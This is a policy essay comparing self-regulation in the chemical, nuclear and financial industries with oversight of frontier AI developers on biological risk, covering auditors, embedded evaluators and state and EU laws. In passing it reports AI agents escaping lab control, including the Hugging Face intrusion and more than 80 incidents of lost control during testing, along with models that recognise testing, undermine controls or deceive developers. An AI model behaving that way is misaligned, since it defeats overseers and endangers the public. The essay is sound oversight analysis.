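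Companies are also more likely to accept a rule that disrupts their business less. The June signatories called screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures, and a company that adopts it can still sell nearly everything it sold before. Filters on an AI model also disrupt little, so labs might accept a law requiring them about as readily as DNA companies have. They would probably be less willing to accept a rule that could delay a model for months, and the consortium's history gives little reason to expect companies to ask for one.

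Benchtop synthesisers are the nearest equivalent to open-weight models, because customers run them on their own premises. The November policy requires each new machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Users of an open-weight model can remove such refusals, so a check on the DNA order is likely to be a more dependable barrier than any safeguard the developer builds into the model.

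## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

DNA sellers had been screening orders for years before outsiders tested how well they did it. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have also regulated themselves, and researchers can compare their promises with decades of records on pollution, accidents and misconduct. The consequences for a member that ignores the rules differ greatly among these industries.

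### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies. Nash surveyed American trade associations' environmental codes and found that they emerged only in industries that citizens and officials thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

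The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes listed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle have complied by making a small cut, such as using less office paper.

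Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had not expelled any company for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote their paper in about 2000. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

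King and Lenox tested the scheme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of emissions that larger factories must report. They had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

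Companies with dirtier plants than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After 1990, members improved their scores slightly more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left. Their firmest conclusion is that they found no sign of members improving faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the scheme had not caused.

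Companies that choose to join the scheme may differ from the rest in ways the data do not show. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for such differences, using records on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and if it joined, its Louisiana plant would also come under the scheme, even though nothing in Louisiana had changed.

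On this comparison, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than non-members' equivalent plants. The plants as a whole were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that reduction. The exact figure is uncertain. The method assumes that a cleaner technique introduced in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana, and the draft, which used a smaller sample, put the effect on pollution per employee between a 2% cut and a 12% rise. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

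A scheme without penalties appeals most to companies that need the reputation it provides. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reputational benefit of membership is worth $3 million a year to a dirty company, and that cleaning up would cost $5 million. If the association enforced its codes, the company would stay out. If it didn't, the company could join, change little and keep most of the $3 million. A clean company with a good reputation would gain less from joining. Economists call this tendency to attract the worst performers adverse selection. King and Lenox add that membership is a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can claim that it followed accepted practice.

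*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two related problems: members may make less effort once they have joined, and companies that stay out can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The poor safety grades of some Seoul signatories suggest that AI pledges have a similar weakness.

### Accidents, and what certification changed

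The evidence on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction from an implied rate of about 4.3.

A different method, matching members' plants with similar ones outside the scheme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. The researchers also report that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants. This is more than the fall in total accidents, which is possible only if other accidents became more common. The size of the reduction is therefore less certain than its direction.

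The same scheme may have worked better for accidents than for pollution because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, so managers have good reason to use what they learn from other members. Emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Similarly, an AI agent that escaped a lab's control would harm the lab itself, while a weak filter on dangerous biology requests would mostly harm people outside it.

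The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. When the Duke Chronicle reported King and Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every Responsible Care member needed certification from an outside body.

Two studies compared members with other companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same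 years.

Certification may still have achieved something, because some companies probably began to prepare before 2005, which would make the change harder to detect. But the results are hard to reconcile with Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

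A likely explanation is that certifiers examined management systems. A company could pass by showing it had procedures for reducing pollution, whether or not pollution fell. An auditor who confirms that an AI lab has a procedure for testing its biological filters may likewise learn little about how well the filters work.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended wide changes, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists management involvement, learning from experience and professionalism among the main themes. Before the end of the year, the operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

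The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each site against standards that often go beyond the law. INPO gives the operator a written report and an overall numerical rating, then checks that the operator has fixed the problems.

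INPO keeps the reports and ratings confidential, but chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The ranking can embarrass weak performers. Poor results also raise an operator's insurance costs, because the operators' collective insurer receives INPO's reports. If an operator still does not respond, INPO's head can go to the operator's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the operator's membership.

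The NRC can go much further, and INPO shares some information with it. Operators must report their own legal violations, and INPO makes sure the NRC learns of any they leave out. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, Rees argues that self-regulation helped to transform nuclear safety. The title refers to why operators accepted self-regulation. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every other plant, so each company had a reason to care how its peers behaved.

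INPO reports that the typical plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accident rates are near record lows. It also acknowledges setbacks, including a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

These figures show that plants improved but not how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites this difficulty with schemes in concentrated industries as one reason the chemical industry is easier to study.

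INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage, which developed over several years.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave several reasons why other industries might struggle to copy it. Electricity companies mostly serve their own regions and compete less than other businesses. They use nearly identical technology and have no trade secrets to protect, and one accident changed the whole industry. Frontier AI developers compete directly and guard their training methods closely. They could more easily share methods for testing biological filters, because a lab loses little commercial advantage by telling a rival how somebody got past a filter.

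INPO's confidentiality would be harder to justify in AI. The institute argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak frankly only if outsiders will not see what they say. But people living near a nuclear plant do not have to rely on INPO's private ratings, because the NRC inspects the plant separately and publishes its findings. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI models, so a confidential rating could be the only independent judgement of a lab's safeguards.

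### FINRA and its supervisor

American stockbrokers have a self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), with much stronger legal powers. In 1938, Congress authorised associations of brokers to regulate their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association took over the regulation of member firms from the New York Stock Exchange. Some people who want a standards body for AI suggest FINRA as a model.

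FINRA is a private non-profit funded largely by fees from about 3,300 member firms. It examines firms, runs licensing tests and writes rules on matters such as how brokers may sell investments. It can fine, suspend or ban people and firms that break the rules. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot simply leave the way a chemical company can leave its trade association.

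The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board also has more public representatives than industry representatives.

Courts may require this public supervision. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, on a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the expulsion. On that reasoning, an AI industry body that could shut a developer out of the market would also need a public agency to review its decisions.

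Critics mainly complain that FINRA is too lenient and notices serious misconduct too late. FINRA and the brokers' association before it examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. In 2009, FINRA reviewed its own work and found that staff had also received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford and failed to pursue them properly. The SEC, a public regulator, also received warnings but missed both men's frauds for years, so public regulation does not guarantee that warnings will lead to action.

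The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. The definition of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a settlement, so some of the advisers may have done nothing wrong. Even so, FINRA appears to let many people with poor records continue to deal with the public.

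Nobody knows whether brokers would behave better or worse if the SEC regulated them directly. The economists could do this research because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. INPO doesn't publish its ratings, so nobody could do the same with them, and FINRA's worse reputation may partly reflect its greater openness.

### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined when sites that had promised to regulate themselves improved their compliance with the law. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow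 through.

Close supervision helps while an explicit threat does not, perhaps because a company that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to behave well and knows that its competitors cannot easily cheat. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. But companies that volunteer without a threat may have been more committed to begin with, so the study does not show that regulators should avoid threats.

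For AI, this suggests that a voluntary accord will do most for companies that already take safety seriously. Developers with the weakest safeguards, whose improvement would matter most, are the least likely to improve because of it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace conventional enforcement.

### How AI developers compare

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
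|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory | Peer pressure, insurance costs and suspension | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not met within the industry, though some laws carry penalties |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Visits by INPO staff and peers | Examinations by FINRA staff | Partly met, mostly by testers whom companies invite |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Weaker, since customers can blame one firm | Partly met |
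| Public regulator | Enforced pollution law but not the codes | NRC | SEC | Partly met in Europe; no American equivalent of the NRC |
| Measurable outcomes | Emissions and accidents | Shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures | Complaints and disciplinary records | Not met for biological harm |

AI developers come closest to meeting the conditions on inspection and reputation. Under the White House accord, however, each company picks its own auditor and could choose a more lenient one, which a nuclear operator cannot do. Amodei's response to the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that at least one chief executive treats a rival's failure as a shared problem. But a lab that markets itself as more careful than its rivals may also win customers when one of them has an accident. An outbreak that investigators traced to one company's model would probably damage all AI developers, as Bhopal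 damaged the whole chemical industry.

The lack of measurable outcomes is the hardest problem to fix. At the rate implied by the accident study, 3,000 chemical plants would have about 130 accidents a year, enough for researchers to detect a large improvement fairly quickly. Biological catastrophes would be so rare that researchers might be unable to tell for decades whether a safety scheme was working. If a scheme halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 (both figures are invented), the chance of 50 years without one would rise from about 61% to about 78%, so such a period would be likely with or without the scheme.

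The accident that changed the nuclear industry released little radiation. AI developers cannot count on such a mild warning in biology, because the first clear evidence of a failed safeguard might be an epidemic. They would have to learn from smaller failures, as INPO does from emergency shutdowns and faulty equipment. For AI, the nearest equivalents are successful jailbreaks, blocked attempts to get help with a pathogen, and safeguards that fail a hidden test. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but they publish too little about what they share for outsiders to judge whether it has improved safeguards.

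## Outside auditors and laws that enforce company rules

Nuclear operators set demanding standards for themselves, but a public regulator can shut their plants. Many people who accept that labs know their own models best want a similar arrangement for AI. Companies would keep writing the detailed rules, outside auditors would check compliance, and companies that broke their rules would face legal penalties. This is the main reply to the complaint that nobody enforces a lab's promises. How well it would work for biological risks depends on what the auditors are allowed to see, and on whether the law sets standards for the rules themselves or only requires companies to follow them.

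### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester finds out what a model can do, as SecureBio did in its week with GPT-5.5, while an auditor finds out whether the company did what it said. An auditor might check, for example, whether the company ran the tests in its framework, whether its biological filter covers every product, and whether staff vetted the people they gave trusted access. A model could do well in every test even if its developer left the filter off for one group of customers. A tester with a standard account would not notice this, but an auditor with the right records might.

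*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons for going beyond tests of a finished model. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of the dangers depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. This example is hard to dismiss, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work itself.

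The second reason is probably the most important for biology, because an outside attacker can exploit a gap in how the company applies its safeguards but cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach.

### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to commission an outside audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

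Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants went on to cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show the separate effect of the method of payment. A chimney reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about a biological filter, so auditors of AI companies would probably have more room to please a client.

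Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. But Anthropic still chooses them.

Government testers do well on both counts, because labs don't appoint them and taxpayers pay them. Their access is weaker, because British and American testers have mostly relied on companies' consent and have mostly examined models rather than the companies' conduct. A bad test result also doesn't block a release by itself, although the Commerce Department's action against Claude Fable 5 in June showed that officials can find another legal power to use if they are worried enough.

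### How far the embedded evaluators had got

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can use some of its internal systems. Anthropic promised such access on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, with "employee-like access". By early December seven arrangements were public:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
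| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business, at Anthropic | Models' abilities, resistance to attack and whether they behave as intended | At an early stage, with less access than METR |
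| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls | Substantive interviews only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is told |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | May not publish results on internal-only models |
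| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these evaluators can stop a release.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest of the seven. It gives six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the negotiations seem to have improved the terms.

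Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only those in the upper two can publish without its permission. SecureBio, the only biology specialist among the evaluators, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic has good reason to read SecureBio's work before publication, because it could contain information hazards. But Anthropic handles sensitive material in the upper tiers with redactions, so this risk does not explain why SecureBio needs approval for the whole report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review.

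Without customer data, METR probably cannot read the conversations in which people sought help with a pathogen, or check directly how many of them Anthropic's monitoring missed. It could still send its own test requests and compare the results with the company's records.

Small teams also limit what outside auditors can check. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion supports his point. Three outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents,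 whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, falls further short of the September pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce, a non-profit, takes no money from OpenAI, only computing and workspace. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish what it asked for and what it got. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

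Critics focus on the limits placed on the assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves individual members of some assessment teams. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises also appear in the evaluators' own announcements.

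Some of these restrictions are easy to defend. A company should be able to screen visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest. It is also reasonable to want time to repair a weakness before an assessor describes it in public, because immediately publishing a reliable way past a biological filter would help attackers. Allowing time for repairs is one of the principles that OpenAI published in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

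One rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is harder to justify. If an employee tells an Apollo assessor that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal.

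OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but thinks it breaks Altman's pledge. He is least impressed by the arrangement with Goodfire, which he compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it, even if it receives no fee.

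Little of this work could have produced results by 4 December. Transluce was due to start its six-week assessment early that month, and Apollo's four-month assessment runs into 2027. More importantly, none of OpenAI's four assessors is looking at biology. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on alignment, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presents the programme as part of how it will meet the White House accord. OpenAI could therefore meet the accord's requirement for an outside auditor without an outside audit of its biological safeguards. Outsiders would still test its models for biological abilities, as SecureBio did.

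### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at the largest AI developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these larger companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise to follow such a framework legally binding.

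The law requires a company to describe its thresholds, its safeguards and how it uses outside evaluators, but it sets no minimum for any of them, so the company chooses what to promise. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. A company that involved no outsiders could simply say so. According to the law firm Steptoe, legislators left out the outside audits that earlier proposals would have required.

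SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as one of the causes. But the definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could matter a great deal, since part of the help novices get from a model seems to be finding the right paper quickly.

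The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In biology, the term mostly covers harm that has already happened. A jailbreak that defeats a biological filter but injures nobody would usually not count, although an industry without frequent accidents most needs to study such near misses. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

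| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company | The Attorney General; a state emergency office receives reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Named as a catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations, under state criteria | The same organisations | None for staying out | January 2027; main state duties due by January 2028 | Named in an early draft but not in the final summary |
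| New York RAISE Act | The company | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Named as a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | The law, with details in a code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The code requires an assessment |

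New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban appears to have been dropped when the governor negotiated the final text.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028, which gives the industry time to train auditors and agree on methods. As in Gujarat, an annual audit by a firm that the company selects and pays may catch less than a random check by someone else.

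California has also tried to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, requires a state agency to recognise "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an intermediate draft would have taken effect only if the state also enacted AB 1405, a separate measure on registering AI auditors, but the final version dropped that condition. In a California State Senate press release, the law's sponsor describes the scheme as voluntary.

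The European Union goes further than any of these states. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. A developer that does not sign the code must show that it meets the Act's duties by other means. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

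### Breaking a rule and weakening a rule

Suppose two companies have published the same rule that a biological filter must block at least 99% of hidden test requests before release. Each has a new model whose filter blocks 95%, letting through five times as many dangerous requests as the rule allows. Repairing the filter would delay the launch by two weeks and cost $20 million in lost sales.

Company A ignores its rule and releases its model. Company B changes "99%" to "95%" in its rule, publishes the new version with a reason, and then releases its model. The public is equally exposed in both cases.

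| Law | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breach | No breach, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach | Probably no breach |
| EU AI Act | Possible breach | Possible breach, if regulators find the filter inadequate |
| Federal and state consumer protection law | Likely breach if it claims to follow its rule | Harder to prove if it was open about the change |
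| Negligence | Liable if the weak filter was careless and caused harm | The same, and the old rule could be evidence against it |

So the American framework laws cover A but mostly not B, and they may not deter even A. One violation would cost A at most $1 million in California, or $2 million if the state also proved that A had falsely claimed to have followed its framework. Waiting would cost it $20 million. A European fine could reach $600 million, given A's worldwide turnover of $20 billion. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $60 million, three times the cost of waiting.

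The Commission could also act against B, because the European duty to reduce risk still applies after a company rewrites its policy. But the Act does not specify how effective a biological filter must be. B would argue that 95% was enough, and officials would need the expertise to prove otherwise. As of December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine these developers for only four months, and it does not seem to have done so yet.

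Real companies have behaved more like B than like A. In February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in May it redefined its higher biological threshold. It published both changes with its reasons, and SB 53 does not seem to have prevented either. A company also has some control over which promises the law covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically break the law.

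SB 53 still has some value against companies like B. Before 2026, a lab could have changed its rule quietly or never published one. Now it has to publish its reason for a change, and it may lose the trust of employees and customers if the reason is bad. But it has up to 30 days after the change to do so, and the model could already be in use by then. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and asks whether a law built on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks.

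### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made what was probably the first public allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that it did not think this model could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have brought a case over the release. The dispute shows how a vague framework protects the company that wrote it, since the state would have to prove what the rule meant before it could prove a breach.

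California's first big case against a frontier lab over its safety practices relies on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. He called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI answers that California has singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

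The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. SB 53's narrow definitions may help explain why the state chose these claims. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers.

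International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay only $200,000. But the court might count them differently, and California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

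The case is about hacking, but a state could use the same laws against a lab that exaggerated the strength of its biological filters. The nuisance claim could apply more widely because it does not depend on a broken promise. It could in principle apply to company B if a judge accepted that releasing a model with a weak filter endangered the public even before anyone misused it. Investigators would also need evidence. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October but accuses the company of stonewalling.

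The FTC has also been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, one of its officials confirmed on 30 September. It does not appear to have announced any charges since. The agency can act against deceptive claims and against unfair practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Its power over unfair practices could matter for biorisk, but this would be an unusual use of a consumer law, because most victims of an outbreak would not be the lab's customers.

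A negligence lawsuit can cover people who never used a company's AI model, but normally only after they have suffered harm. Victims of an outbreak would also struggle to trace it to the model.

Under SB 813 as first proposed in 2025, a developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. An injured person suing the developer would have had to prove otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The official summary of the final law does not mention the presumption. Without it, companies cannot use a weak certificate to gain this protection, but they also have less reason to volunteer for certification unless customers or insurers start to ask for it.

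### Washington and the states

The United States has no federal law that lets officials routinely block dangerous models before release. In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review compulsory. The bill would have given someone outside the company the power to stop a release, which no embedded evaluator has. Critics could fairly ask whether the government has enough qualified testers to avoid long delays. A review could also become political if the law did not say what officials should look for.

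Some politicians want to override existing state AI laws. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed national framework that would replace many of them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress.

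The case for a single national law is reasonable because a model is the same in California and New York, and pathogens cross state borders. Several slightly different reporting duties would take up safety staff's time without making the model safer. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

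But overriding state laws would help only if Congress replaced them with an adequate national law. If Congress just removed them, companies in the United States would return to voluntary frameworks, backed by consumer law and private lawsuits. A national law that copied SB 53 would at least cover the whole country, but it would still not apply to company B.

### Paperwork and outdated rules

Audits can easily become a formality, as outside certification under Responsible Care seems to have done. An auditor of an AI company would learn more from a surprise test than from reading written procedures. The auditor could pick a random day, send the biological filter a set of test requests without telling the monitoring staff, and then ask to see how they responded.

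Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own independence. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Transluce will report its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. These standards apply only if companies agree to them, and an evaluator that insists on them could lose the job to one that doesn't. A law could prevent this by making the terms compulsory for every auditor.

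Fixed rules also go out of date quickly in this field. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less, some models that can help with biology will fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The screen-based virology tests quickly stopped being useful, which suggests that a biological threshold written into a statute would be even harder to keep up to date.

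Letting companies write the details avoids this problem, but it also lets company B escape. The European approach is a compromise, because the general duty stays in the law while the code and each company's methods can change. This is demanding for the regulator, which must judge those methods case by case.

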